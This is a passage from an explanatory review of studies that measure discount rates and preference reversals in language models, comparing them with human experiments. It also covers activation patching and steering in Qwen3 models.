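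GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro passed. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and two versions of Meta's Llama 2 failed because they sometimes chose $0 now over a sum of money later. No discount function explains that choice, because even a tiny weight on a future $1,000 makes it worth more than nothing. These models may have been responding to the word "now" without comparing the amounts. The smallest Llama 2 model and Mistral 7B failed because their valuations did not fall steadily with delay.

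More recent models can have similar trouble. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a choice between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum, of about $25, $55 or $85, after a longer delay. It then fitted a surface showing how often each model waited at each combination of delay and premium (the percentage gained by waiting). Anyone who discounts ordinarily should wait more often as the premium rises and less often as the delay grows. Most of the surfaces lacked this pattern, including those of several models that reason at length before answering.

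Researchers can easily miss such failures if they report only a summary figure. For example, GPT-3.5 made a larger share of patient choices than GPT-4 in Goli and Singh's experiment (22% against 16%), but it ignored the amounts. A fitted discount rate can also mislead. If δ and μ in Goli and Singh's formula both become very large while ln(1+δ)/μ stays at some constant *c*, the odds of waiting approach e^(−cd/12), where *d* is the number of months between the two rewards. These odds depend on the delay but not on the interest rate. Fitting the formula to GPT-3.5's answers could therefore produce an enormous discount rate, which would wrongly suggest that the model had compared the amounts and found the later one too small. Goli and Singh avoided this mistake by first checking whether the choices responded to interest, and they did not estimate a rate for GPT-3.5.

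Leaving out models that fail such a check is reasonable, but it limits the conclusion. Ross and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that three models were less patient than people, and it gives no discount rate for the other six. For anyone who wants financial advice from those six, failing the check is more worrying than a steep discount rate would be.

### Putting the rates in one unit

This research uses three kinds of discount rate. Psychologists usually report a hyperbolic *k* per day. Goli and Singh report δ, a yearly rate that compounds once a year. The rate *r* in the exponential function e^(−rd) compounds continuously, so it is lower than δ for the same choices (δ = e^r − 1).

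The difference between continuous and annual compounding is small for ordinary interest rates but large for the rates in these experiments. Thaler's median participant, who wanted $60 in a year in place of $15 now, had a continuous rate of 139% per year but an annually compounded rate (δ) of 300%. Comparing the 139% with GPT-4's 119% would wrongly suggest that Thaler's participants and GPT-4 were almost equally impatient, because GPT-4's figure is a δ and so is comparable to the 300%.

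It is easier to ask how much money in a year would be as good as $100 now. For the three kinds of rate, the answers are:

- Hyperbolic, with *k* per day: 100 × (1 + 365*k*)
- Exponential, with yearly rate δ: 100 × (1 + δ)
- Exponential, with continuous yearly rate *r*: 100 × e^r

Kirby, Petry and Bickel's control group had an average *k* of 0.013 per day, which makes $100 now worth the same as 100 × (1 + 0.013 × 365), or about $575, in a year. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to Claude and Gemini, and both had a *k* of 0.0016 per day, which makes $100 now worth the same as about $158 in a year. At GPT-4's δ of 119%, $100 now is worth the same as $219 in a year.

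A hyperbolic chooser's yearly discount rate falls as the delay grows, so the same *k* gives a different yearly rate at each delay. With *k* = 0.013 per day, $100 now is as good as $139 in 30 days, which compounds to a rate of about 5,400% per year. The rate is 475% per year for a one-year wait and 148% for a three-year wait. A fair comparison therefore has to use the same delay for every chooser. The table gives the later sum that would be as good as $100 now at three delays.

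| Chooser | 30 days | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: control group, Kirby, Petry and Bickel | $139 | $575 | $1,524 |
| People: Thaler's participants | $133 | $333–$400 | $667 |
| GPT-4, offered dollars: Goli and Singh | $107 | $219 | $1,047 |
| Claude and Gemini: Rios-Sialer and colleagues | $105 | $158 | $275 |
| People: Shelley's experiments, as cited by Goli and Singh | $100–$102 | $104–$130 | $112–$220 |

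Thaler's figures are his participants' median answers, rescaled to $100. The one-year figure is a range because he asked about that delay in two sets of questions. The other rows are calculated from each study's fitted curve. This extends the questionnaire results beyond the longest delay tested, about six months, and assumes that GPT-4 would have discounted the first month like any other.

Whether a model looks more patient than people depends heavily on which people it is compared with, because at all three delays the models fall between the most and least patient groups. GPT-4 looked impatient because Goli and Singh compared it with experiments in which people discounted at 30% per year or less. It would have looked patient beside Kirby, Petry and Bickel's controls. Claude and Gemini look patient beside those controls but would look somewhat impatient beside Shelley's participants.

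People discount small sums more steeply than large ones (the magnitude effect), which probably explains part of the gap between the groups of people. Thaler's prize was $15 and the questionnaire's largest reward is $85, while Goli and Singh's rewards started at 1,000 tokens. A better comparison would give a model and a group of people identical questions.

The table suggests that Claude and Gemini are more patient than GPT-4 was, but it is unclear by how much. The difference grows from $2 at 30 days to almost $800 at three years, largely because Goli and Singh fitted an exponential curve, while the questionnaire is based on a hyperbolic one, which is much flatter at long delays.

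### Whose preference the questions measure

None of these models received any money or had a use for it. A choice of $100 now could reflect a guess at what a typical person would choose, advice to someone in the user's position, or learned information about interest rates. It could also reflect a tendency of the model's own, which would matter most for predicting how it behaves as an agent.

The prompt partly determines which of these a study measures. Goli and Singh asked the model to play a survey participant, so a good answer is one that a participant would give. Ross and colleagues told the model only that it had two monetary options and must choose one, which leaves it unclear who gets the money. A model told to choose for a user is giving advice, and a sensible adviser would want to know whether the user has debts, savings or a bill due soon.

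GPT-4's explanations suggest that it filled in such details itself. Goli and Singh used a statistical method that groups words by how often they appear together, and found that the explanations mostly concerned the risk of waiting, other uses for the money, and urgent needs. GPT-4 wrote more about risk as the delay grew. When the interest rate rose, it wrote less about other investments and more about urgent needs. GPT-4 has no urgent need for money, so it was reasoning about an imagined person who might, and the measured discount rate depends on how poor or cautious that person is.

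The model gave these explanations before choosing, so its final answer was conditioned on them, though a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice. Asking for explanations more than doubled the share of patient answers. In Ross and colleagues' prompt, the reason came after the answer, too late to affect the choice.

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces a conversation with a model that had answered a list of choices between 20 cents in four weeks and a sooner sum that fell from 20 cents to 13. Asked how it had arrived at its answers, the model said it had no preferences or use for money, and attributed the answers to "a model of common human decision-making". It identified the list as a standard test of discounting and cited the economist David Laibson's research on hyperbolic discounters. It then described estimating the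 point at which a person would plausibly switch from the sooner sum to the later one.

This is one model's account of itself, and such accounts are often wrong, but the reply shows that the model recognised the test and knew what economists expect people to do. If it used that knowledge to choose its answers, a hyperbolic curve fitted to them would largely reproduce published findings about people. Ross and colleagues changed the wording of the original experiments to make memorised answers less likely, but acknowledge that they can't rule out memorisation.

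The 20-cent list is also too coarse to separate a preference from financial knowledge. The model described the wait as three extra weeks, over which going from 19 cents to 20 is a return of about 140% per year. A model that followed bank interest rates would wait for the 20 cents, and so would one that discounted at 100% per year.

Financial knowledge would produce a much lower discount rate than those in the table. A user who can save and borrow at 5% per year should take $100 now over any payment of less than $105 in a year, and wait for anything more, however impatient they are. A model giving this advice would appear to have a discount rate of 5% per year, whatever its own preferences. GPT-4's 119% and the 58% for Claude and Gemini over one year are too high to come from ordinary savings rates. These models must have been allowing for something else, such as high-interest debt or the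 chance that the payment never arrives, or calculating poorly.

An experimenter can check whether bad arithmetic explains a model's high discount rate by stating the interest rate in the prompt. At 5%, a model that understands the problem should refuse to give up $100 today for $104 in a year, but accept $106. If it does, its arithmetic is good enough, and a higher discount rate on the same questions without a stated interest rate must come from what it assumes about the user or the payment. The experimenter could then add to the prompt that payment is certain and that the user has no debts or urgent expenses. If the model still demanded $158 in a year, it would have a default that those assumptions don't explain. If a model fails the first test, it can't do the calculation, and its other answers are weak evidence of how patient it is.

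Even a default of this kind might apply only to one role. Ross and colleagues had GPT-4 answer questions about gambles while playing people of different ages and while advising them. Its aversion to losses shifted differently in the two roles. When advising, for instance, it recommended that senior citizens worry less about losses than teenagers or middle-aged people. The researchers asked each question only ten times and did not repeat the comparison for delayed payments. If delays work the same way, though, a discount rate measured while a model plays a survey participant may not apply when it gives advice, and neither rate necessarily applies when it decides whether to finish a task of its own.

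## Hyperbolic curves and direct tests for reversal

Reversals depend on how the discount rate changes with delay, so some researchers have tried to measure a model's whole discount curve. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Utility Engineering* that more capable language models discount more hyperbolically. If that is right, those models should reverse some of their choices.

### Measuring the curve

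Mazeika and colleagues studied many kinds of preference in language models, including political views and willingness to have their values changed. To test discounting, they offered each model a choice between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times that amount 1 to 60 months later.

For each delay, they fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve showing how the model's chance of waiting rose with the later sum. The model is indifferent between $1,000 now and the later sum at which that chance is one half. Dividing $1,000 by that sum gives the weight on a reward at that delay. For example, if a model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $2,500 in 15 months, a reward 15 months away has a weight of 0.4.

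Doing this for every delay produces a discount curve without assuming its shape, whereas Goli and Singh had assumed an exponential. Mazeika and colleagues then fitted an exponential and a hyperbola to each model's curve and compared the average errors. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the hyperbola fitted closely and the exponential poorly. The hyperbola fitted better, and the exponential worse, for models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects.

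This trend probably doesn't arise only because more capable models give less erratic answers. If it did, both functions should have fitted those models better. But the trend covers only models that produced a consistent curve, because the researchers excluded the others.

As described earlier, a close hyperbolic fit could also come from a mixture of constant discount rates, arithmetic errors, or what the model has learned from research on people. A model might mix rates by answering as a different person each time, and more capable models have probably learned the research better.

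### A predicted reversal

A hyperbolic curve implies specific reversals. With an illustrative *k* of 0.1 per month, a model offered $1,000 now or $1,300 in six months values the later sum at 1,300/1.6, or about $813, and takes the $1,000. If both payments are delayed by two years, the values are 1,000/3.4, or about $294, and 1,300/4, or $325, so the model chooses the $1,300.

More generally, let the later reward be *R* times the sooner one and arrive *g* months after it. A hyperbolic chooser takes the sooner reward when it is immediate if *R* is below 1 + kg, which is 1.6 here. If *R* is also above 1, the choice switches when the sooner reward is this many months away:

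d = (1 + kg − R) / (k(R − 1))

For the $1,300, this gives 0.3/0.03, or 10 months. The model should plan to wait for the $1,300 until 10 months before the $1,000 is due, and then switch to the $1,000.

Mazeika and colleagues always offered $1,000 now as one of the options. They never asked about a pair of delayed rewards, so they could not have observed a reversal.

Predicting the distant choice from their data requires two further assumptions. The first is that the model's preferences are transitive. At *k* = 0.1, the model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $3,400 in 24 months, and between $1,000 now and $4,000 in 30 months. If its preferences are transitive, it is also indifferent between the $3,400 and the $4,000, so an extra 18% is enough to make it wait from month 24 to month 30, compared with an extra 60% to wait six months from today. The second assumption is that these percentages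 also hold for smaller sums such as $1,000 and $1,300.

A different chooser could give the same answers in this experiment and never reverse. Suppose it considers only the gap between the two dates, and always requires 60% more for a six-month gap, 120% more for a 12-month gap, and so on. When the sooner reward is immediate, the gap equals the delay, so its curve is a hyperbola. But it turns down the $1,300 however far away the two dates are, because the gap is always six months.

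Such a chooser's preferences are not transitive. It would treat $1,000 now as equal to $1,600 in six months, and $1,600 in six months as equal to $2,560 in twelve months, but it would accept $2,200 in twelve months when comparing that directly with $1,000 now. Some people show a milder version of this pattern, called subadditivity, which the 61-country survey measured.

Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence that capable models have transitive preferences. In a separate test on 500 varied outcomes, the largest models showed cyclic preferences (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. This makes the predicted reversal plausible for those models, but asking them the distant question would settle whether it occurs with far fewer assumptions.

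### Does a hyperbola mean more weight on the future?

Mazeika and colleagues consider the trend towards hyperbolic curves highly significant because it implies that larger models "place considerable weight on future value". But that weight depends on how steep the curve is as well as on its shape. The table shows the present value of $1,000 at three delays for four illustrative choosers. One exponential chooser's rate is set to match the first hyperbola at six months, and the other's to match it at 60 months.

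| Chooser | 6 months | 24 months | 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 per month | $625 | $294 | $143 |
| Exponential, about 7.8% per month | $625 | $153 | $9 |
| Exponential, about 3.2% per month | $823 | $459 | $143 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 per month | $143 | $40 | $16 |

The first two rows support the researchers' reading. Their choosers agree on the value of a reward six months away, but the hyperbolic one values a reward five years away about 15 times as much as the other does. The third row is evidence against that reading, because its exponential chooser gives more weight than the first hyperbolic chooser to everything between now and five years. The last chooser is perfectly hyperbolic but cares very little about the future. Only the height of a model's curve shows whether the model gives the future considerable weight, and a good hyperbolic fit does not determine that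 height.

Giving weight to the future also doesn't guarantee patient behaviour. The first chooser in the table gives distant rewards enough weight to plan to hold out for $1,300, but it abandons that plan ten months before the $1,000 arrives.

### Estimating present bias from two answers

Another way to infer a reversal is to estimate the present bias factor β. Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, asked seven models how much money in one year (*X*) and in ten years (*Y*) would be as attractive as $100 now. They put each question to each model 100 times. For a β–δ chooser,

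100 = βδX and 100 = βδ¹⁰Y

Dividing one equation by the other gives δ⁹ = X/Y, and β is then 100/(δX).

The median β for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was 1.13, so it discounted the first year less than later ones. Answers of $100 for one year and $310 for ten would produce this β and a δ of 0.88. A chooser with those values would reverse in the opposite direction from a person with present bias. It would choose $105 in a year over $100 now, because it requires no extra money to wait the first year. But it would choose $100 in five years over $105 in six, because it discounts each later year by 12%.

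The other estimates are less convincing. Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok report a δ above 1 for four models, which would mean those models wanted more money for waiting one year than for waiting ten. This is hard to reconcile with the models' median answers, which ranged from $100 to $110 for one year and from $150 to $310 for ten. Any combination of these gives a δ between 0.88 and 0.97. Both questions offered $100 now, so the estimates of β are also predictions about choices the models never faced.

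### Moving both rewards into the future

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models from eight developers for 30 biases, using scenarios in which a manager has to make a decision. Their test for hyperbolic discounting had both a near and a far version. In the near version, the model chose between a reward now and a larger one after a delay. In the far version, both rewards were postponed by the same period, which was much longer than that delay.

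Each model was given 1,000 such pairs, five for each of 200 scenarios, with details written by GPT-4o. The model answered the near and far versions in separate calls, so it could not copy its earlier answer. It could reason freely before choosing a point on a seven-point scale.

For most of the 30 biases, the score for a pair of answers was

(a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the answers to the two versions, and the sign flips if the options appear in the opposite order. Suppose that 7 means a strong preference for the sooner reward. A model that answers 6 in the near version and 2 in the far one scores 4/6, or 0.67. A positive score means that the model leaned more towards the sooner reward when it was immediate, and random answers average out to zero.

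The 20 models averaged about 0.25 on hyperbolic discounting. (The published average of 0.24 seems to include a baseline that answered at random.) Microsoft's small Phi-3.5 scored by far the highest, at 0.80. No model had a negative average. Meta's smallest Llama scored 0.00, but it failed to choose an option in a third of all the bias tests. The table compares larger and smaller models from the same families.

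| Family | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o: 0.22 | GPT-4o mini: 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 | 405B: 0.38 | 8B: 0.11 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Pro: 0.15 | Flash: 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 | 27B: 0.18 | 9B: 0.35 |
| Mistral | Large: 0.22 | Small: 0.23 |
| WizardLM-2 | 8x22B: 0.02 | 7B: 0.26 |

If larger models discount more hyperbolically, they should tend to score higher on the direct test. The larger model scored higher in the GPT-4o and Llama families, but the smaller one scored higher in the Gemini, Gemma and WizardLM families. The test therefore does not reproduce the trend that Mazeika and colleagues found. The two studies used different models and different kinds of question, so this result casts doubt on the trend but does not refute it.

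The scores also don't show how often a model reversed. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so a model that moves from 7 to 5 still prefers the sooner reward but scores 0.29. One that moves from 2 to 1 prefers the later reward both times and scores 0.5. If the test for hyperbolic discounting used the usual formula, GPT-4o's 0.22 could come from complete switches, from 7 to 1, in about a quarter of the pairs, or from small shifts in most pairs with no reversals. Counting the pairs in which the answer crossed the midpoint, in each direction, would distinguish these cases.

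A low score is no proof of consistency either, because a hyperbolic chooser waits at both distances if the later reward is large enough.

Even a confirmed reversal would be weak evidence about an agent partway through a long task, because the test is done in one sitting. It would matter more across separate conversations. A user who asked the model about two payments that were both far off, and asked again when the sooner one was due, would probably get contradictory advice.

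### The survey questions in CogBench

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) gave 35 models the questions from the 61-country survey as one of seven psychology experiments. One pair of questions could reveal a reversal. The first offers $500 now or $600 in 12 months, and the second delays both payments by 12 months. Unlike Malberg and colleagues, Coda-Forno and colleagues left the model's earlier answers in the prompt, so a model could stay consistent by following them.

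CogBench reports only the survey's total score, from 0 to 19, which mixes impatience with the anomalies. A model that always chooses the sooner option gets the full 19, including a point for each of the four questions about anomalies, although it never reverses a choice. The published results therefore reflect patience. Google's text-bison and the basic version of Llama 2 70B were short-sighted, Claude and the chat version of Llama 2 70B were much more far-sighted, and GPT-4 was close to the average person. The two Llama models differ only in the extra training that turned one into a chatbot, so this training can apparently change a model's patience a great deal.

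Separating out the present-bias question would not necessarily expose a hyperbolic chooser. Claude and Gemini had a *k* of 0.0016 per day in the more recent questionnaire described earlier. By the formula above, a chooser with that *k* would switch from $500 to $600 a year later only once the $500 was more than 1,200 days away, or over three years. It would take the $500 both now and in 12 months, and so would appear consistent. A later payment of $750 would work better, because the switch would come at 105 days and asking about the same two dates would reveal the reversal.

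### Experiments on newer models

The models in both of these studies are at least two years old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the paired test on the leading models of 2026. More recent experiments tend to include only half of the test. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) tests whether changing a model's internal activity makes its advice more patient. The user in its prompt can take one sum now or another after a delay, so one option is always immediate.

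*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* has the opposite gap, because it offers choices between a payment in one week and another in four weeks, but no matching choices in which the sooner payment is immediate. Adding them would have been simple but might have revealed little about several of the 12 models. Grok 3 and Gemma 3 gave the same answer on every trial, even when the prompt described a disaster or told them to focus on the present. A model like that would pass any test for reversal without weighing the delays. Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the same question varied widely. GPT-4o, whose discount curve had looked orderly to Mazeika and colleagues, discounted more steeply when told to be future-oriented.

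### When no discount function fits

A weight for a delayed reward depends on an indifference point: the later sum that is exactly as good as a given sum now. For that point to exist, the model has to become more willing to wait as the later sum rises. For the weights to form a discount function, the sum it requires must also rise with the delay. The surfaces that *Sparks of Rationality* fitted to models' choices test both conditions, and most of them lacked the expected pattern. They come from this formula:

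P(wait) = σ(b₀ + b_d·d + b_p·r)

Here *d* is the number of days between the two rewards, *r* is the premium for waiting, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Usually b_d is negative and b_p is positive, so the premium needed to keep the chance of waiting at one half rises by −b_d/b_p for each extra day. For example, if b_d is −0.02 and b_p is 4, the required premium rises by half a percentage point per day.

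For Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B model, the required premium fell as the delay grew, even when the model reasoned before answering. Such a model might require a 30% premium to wait 10 days but only 15% to wait 40. This implies a weight of 0.77 on a reward 10 days away and 0.87 on one 40 days away. The same reward would then be worth more if it arrived later, which exponential, hyperbolic and β–δ discounting all rule out.

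Of the models, Qwen3-8B came closest to the expected pattern. It required larger premiums for longer delays whether or not it reasoned first, although reasoning changed the amounts. All of these models are fairly small (4 to 70 billion parameters), so the result may not hold for the leading models. A fitted slope can also mislead if a model nearly always waits, because the slope then depends on a handful of unusual answers.

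A reversal is hard to interpret without a discount function. A model might choose $1,300 in the distant pair and $1,000 in the near one, but if its choices don't respond sensibly to delays and amounts, the switch isn't evidence that it puts extra weight on the present. A model that chose at random would show the textbook reversal in a quarter of pairs and the opposite switch in another quarter. Experimenters therefore need to count switches in both directions, as Read and colleagues did with people. Some models are too impatient for the usual questions to measure. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B preferred $31 today to $620 in a week.

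The choices collected for *Sparks of Rationality* already include a direct test for reversal. Its second set of questions used seven pairs of amounts, such as $20 and $25, at several pairs of dates. A model chose between $20 today and $25 in two weeks, between $20 in two weeks and $25 in four, and between $20 in four weeks and $25 in six. The fitted formula treats these three questions as identical, because the gap is always 14 days and the premium always 25%.

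Comparing how often each model waited in the three questions would distinguish between exponential, β–δ and hyperbolic discounting. An exponential chooser would wait equally often in all three. A β–δ chooser would wait less often when the $20 was available today, but equally often in the other two. A hyperbolic chooser would wait more often the further away both payments were.

The premiums in these questions are too large to reveal reversals in a patient model. At a *k* of 0.0016 per day, a two-week delay reduces a reward's value by only about 2%, and the smallest premium on offer was about 17% ($7 instead of $6). A hyperbolic chooser with that *k* would nearly always wait, so its answers would look like those of a patient exponential chooser. To detect its reversals, an experimenter would first have to estimate *k* from choices with an immediate option, and could then use the formula for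 the switching point to set the amounts and dates in the paired test.

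## One model examined closely: how stable is its discount rate?

A discount rate predicts choices only if it stays roughly the same from one question to the next. Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured the discount rate of Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, in several ways. On one test the model looked several times more patient than people, and on another it gave up hundreds of dollars to avoid waiting a week.

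The study used the original Qwen3-4B for the money questions and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to examine the model's internals. The second version, a July 2025 update, never reasons separately before it answers, which makes its internal steps easier to compare between prompts.

### The $620 refusal

The researchers told Qwen3-4B that it was a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances. They then gave it Kirby, Petry and Bickel's 27 questions and asked for one-word answers, "now" or "later". Its choices implied a *k* of 0.0025 per day, about a fifth of the 0.013 for the human control group. That *k* was consistent with 24 of its 27 answers.

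Next, they looked for the exact later sum at which the model changed its answer to each question. They kept the immediate sum and the delay fixed and varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, repeatedly halving the range in which the switch could lie.

One question offers $31 today or $85 in seven days. At the questionnaire's estimate of *k*, 0.0025 per day, the $85 is worth 85/(1 + 0.0025 × 7), or about $83.50 today, so the model should wait. But when it had to explain its reasoning before answering, it took the $31. It did the same when the later sum was $620, which is worth 620/1.0175, or about $609 today, at the same *k*. A hyperbolic chooser would take the $31 over the $620 only if its *k* were above (620/31 − 1)/7, or about 2.7 per day, more than 1,000 times the questionnaire's estimate.

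The two results conflict partly because the low *k* comes from one-word answers and the $620 refusal from an answer with an explanation. The explanations relied on stock phrases. At $85 the model mentioned potential inflation, although prices would have to almost triple in a week to justify its choice. At $620 it repeated that money today could meet immediate needs.

However, the one-word answers also conflict with each other. A chooser with a single *k* would show the same *k* at every switching point. The search using these answers found a switching point for 26 of the 27 questions, and the median *k* at those points was 0.018 per day, seven times the questionnaire's estimate. The highest was 0.657, at which $100 today is as good as about $560 in a week.

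The questionnaire can miss this because each question tests only one pair of amounts. A model that chooses $60 in 14 days over $25 today gets the same score whether it would also have waited for $30 or would have refused anything below $59. The questionnaire's *k* therefore summarizes 27 choices, and in this model it does not predict how the model chooses when the amounts change.

The table shows how many of the 27 questions had a switching point. The researchers also tested the larger Qwen3-8B and asked both models to answer as a patient in treatment for heroin addiction.

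| Model and role | One-word answers | Explained answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary adult | 26 | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B, heroin patient | 24 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary adult | 8 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B, heroin patient | 9 | 13 |

Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat a missing switching point as a sign of extreme present bias. That fits the smaller model's explained answers, but probably not the larger model's one-word answers. Qwen3-8B had a *k* of only 0.0016 on the questionnaire, so it must have chosen the later reward on most questions at their ordinary amounts. If the search then found no switch, it was most likely because the model kept choosing the later reward even when there was almost nothing to gain. In one explained answer, it chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today.

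Qwen3-4B's explanations also don't reliably match its choices. When playing the heroin patient, it once wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then answered "later". In the same role, it chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but chose to wait when the later amount was $925. It gave nearly the same explanation both times.

### Choosing an option that pays out too late

The team also ran a test that had a right answer. It gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. Most of the prompts also told the model to choose whatever gave the greatest benefit by a deadline, such as within two years. When the deadline was one, two or five years, only the $20,000 would arrive in time, so a model that picked the ten-year option had failed to use the dates, however patient it was.

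Each model answered 960 prompts, covering every combination of nine deadlines and a version without one, three reward sizes, eight descriptions of the situation, two label styles and both orders of the options. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which each of four models chose the ten-year option. The correct figure in the first three columns is zero.

| Model | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | No deadline |
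|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 47% | 50% | 53% | 96% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55% | 82% | 92% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 1% | 3% | 88% |

At these three deadlines, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 nearly always picked whichever option was listed first, and the size of the reward made almost no difference. Because each option was listed first in half the prompts, the model chose one that would pay out too late about half the time. When the deadline exactly matched one of the payment dates, at six months or ten years, it chose correctly in both orders.

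The leading models in the test did much better. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 chose the $20,000 in 95% to 100% of cases with these deadlines. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that the Claude models simply take the sooner option whenever the deadline is under ten years. But the larger sum arrives in exactly ten years, so a model that compared the dates would do the same. Moving that payment to year seven and setting an eight-year deadline would separate the two explanations, because a model that compared the dates would then take the larger sum, while one with a fixed ten-year cutoff would still take the sooner option.

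Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the deadline test, but its preference was unstable when there was no deadline. It chose the ten-year sum 94% of the time when that sum was listed second and 17% when it was listed first. Its 55% average therefore mostly reflects a tendency to pick the second option rather than mild patience. The larger Claude Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year sum more than 90% of the time in either order.

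Position effects this large can look like a preference reversal. Suppose an experimenter lists the sooner payment second when it is close and first when it is distant. A model that always picks the second option will take the sooner payment in the near question and the later one in the distant question, which is the textbook pattern of a reversal. Experimenters can avoid this by asking each question in both orders.

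GPT-5.4 came closest to weighing delay against money. With no deadline, it chose $100,000 in ten years over $20,000 in six months 62.5% of the time, and it chose the ten-year option every time when the payment rose to $300,000. Waiting for those larger sums represents a return of about 18% and 33% per year, respectively. Researchers can estimate a discount rate from choices that respond to the return in this way.

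### Finding the preference inside the model

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers (36 in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507). At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for the layers whose activations determine whether the model chooses the sooner or the later option.

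The researchers began with 300 pairs of short-term and long-term answers that contained no words about time. One pair contrasted troubleshooting with building a team's culture and abilities. They trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations to tell which kind of answer the model was reading. On new pairs, accuracy reached 99.2% at layer 26.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The classifier was already about 80% accurate at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, so much of its accuracy must come from the wording. Even perfect accuracy would show only that the activations contain the distinction, not that the model uses it when choosing.

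To test whether the model uses it, the researchers changed the model's activations and checked whether its choice changed. In one example, the model chose between $20,000 in six months and $500,000 in ten years. It took the $20,000 when the prompt set an eight-month deadline and the $500,000 when there was no deadline. The researchers saved the activations from the prompt with the deadline. Then they ran the prompt without the deadline and replaced some of the activations at a single layer with the saved ones. Doing this at layer 20 had little effect, but doing it at layer 24 switched the model's choice to the $20,000.

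Repeating this on 71 pairs of prompts, one component at a time, showed the largest effect in the part of layer 24 that moves information between tokens. The preference became clearly visible in the activations only at the markers between the user's message and the model's reply. Several methods identified layers 17 to 35 as the most important.

That range covers more than half of the model, and the same layers also carry unrelated information, such as whether an earlier step in a calculation contained an error. The experiment also provides much less evidence about what produces the model's default preference than about the effect of deadlines, because only 10 of the 71 pairs compared two prompts that both lacked a deadline. In nine Qwen3 models of different sizes, the most important component of this kind was about two thirds of the way through the layers, but overwriting it had a much smaller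 effect in the larger models.

### Shifting the preference

The researchers then tried to make the model more or less patient. They subtracted the average activations for the short-term answers from the average for the long-term ones, which gave a direction from short-term towards long-term. They added multiples of this direction to the activations while the model ran, a method called steering.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured the effect of steering on 20 new questions by comparing the probability the model assigned to the wording of each answer. Without steering, the long-term answer was about 1.2 times as probable per token as the short-term one. With the strongest steering, it was about 4 times as probable. They describe this 3.4-fold increase as a change in the odds, but it does not mean that the model would choose the long-term answer 3.4 times as often.

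Steering also changed what the model wrote. When asked what a team should focus on during a major organisational challenge, it wrote about resilience and shared purpose if steered towards the long term, and about immediate communication and deadlines if steered towards the short term. Slightly stronger steering made its text incoherent. Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, several layers before the one where the classifier had worked best.

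Those questions did not ask the model to weigh sums of money against delays, so they can't show how far its discount rate moved. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* measured that change in the much larger Qwen3-32B. Its steering direction came from answers about plans and priorities, such as what a team could deliver in 30 days or where it wanted to be in ten years. The researchers then asked the model whether a user should take one sum now or another after a delay between an hour and ten years. From the share of offers the model turned down, they estimated how many times larger the later sum had to be for the model to recommend waiting.

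Without steering, the later sum had to be 2.67 times the immediate one, averaged over the delays, for the model to accept it. The strongest steering towards the short term raised this ratio to 8.34, and the strongest towards the long term lowered it to 1.12. The gap was widest at ten years, where the required sums differed by a factor of more than 56. At that delay, the model steered towards the short term still chose the immediate sum when the later one was 100 times as large, the highest ratio the researchers offered. The ten-year results imply yearly discount rates of at least 58% with short-term steering and about 6% with long-term steering.

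Steering in random directions had a smaller effect that did not consistently favour either option, so the change did not come simply from disturbing the model. But the disturbance was very large, up to almost 70% of the size of the activations. The direction may also represent more than patience, because long-term answers tend to be less urgent and more abstract. On a trip-planning test, moderate steering towards the long term improved the model's score for common-sense details, while very strong steering lowered it.

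Steering a model's attitude to risk can also change its patience. Leng and Nguyen, in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs* (2025), found a direction that ordered several models' choices between lotteries from cautious to bold. Steering towards boldness lowered a model's implied discount rate, making it more patient, and steering towards caution raised the rate. Among people, by contrast, the more cautious are usually more patient.

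One possible reason is that the models treat a delayed payment as one that might never arrive. This fits Goli and Singh's experiment, where GPT-4's explanations mentioned risk more often when the delay was longer. If so, part of what looks like a discount rate is a judgement about risk. An agent that became more cautious during a task, perhaps after several tools had failed, might then choose quicker rewards even if it valued the future as much as before.

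### Telling a model to be patient

Unlike changing a model's activations, changing its prompt doesn't require access to its internals. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* told 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented, then gave them the list of choices between a sum in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. It scored each answer by the share of its value that a payment keeps over the extra three weeks, which could range from 0.62 to 0.95. For a hyperbolic chooser, those limits correspond to a *k* of about 0.037 and 0.0026 per day.

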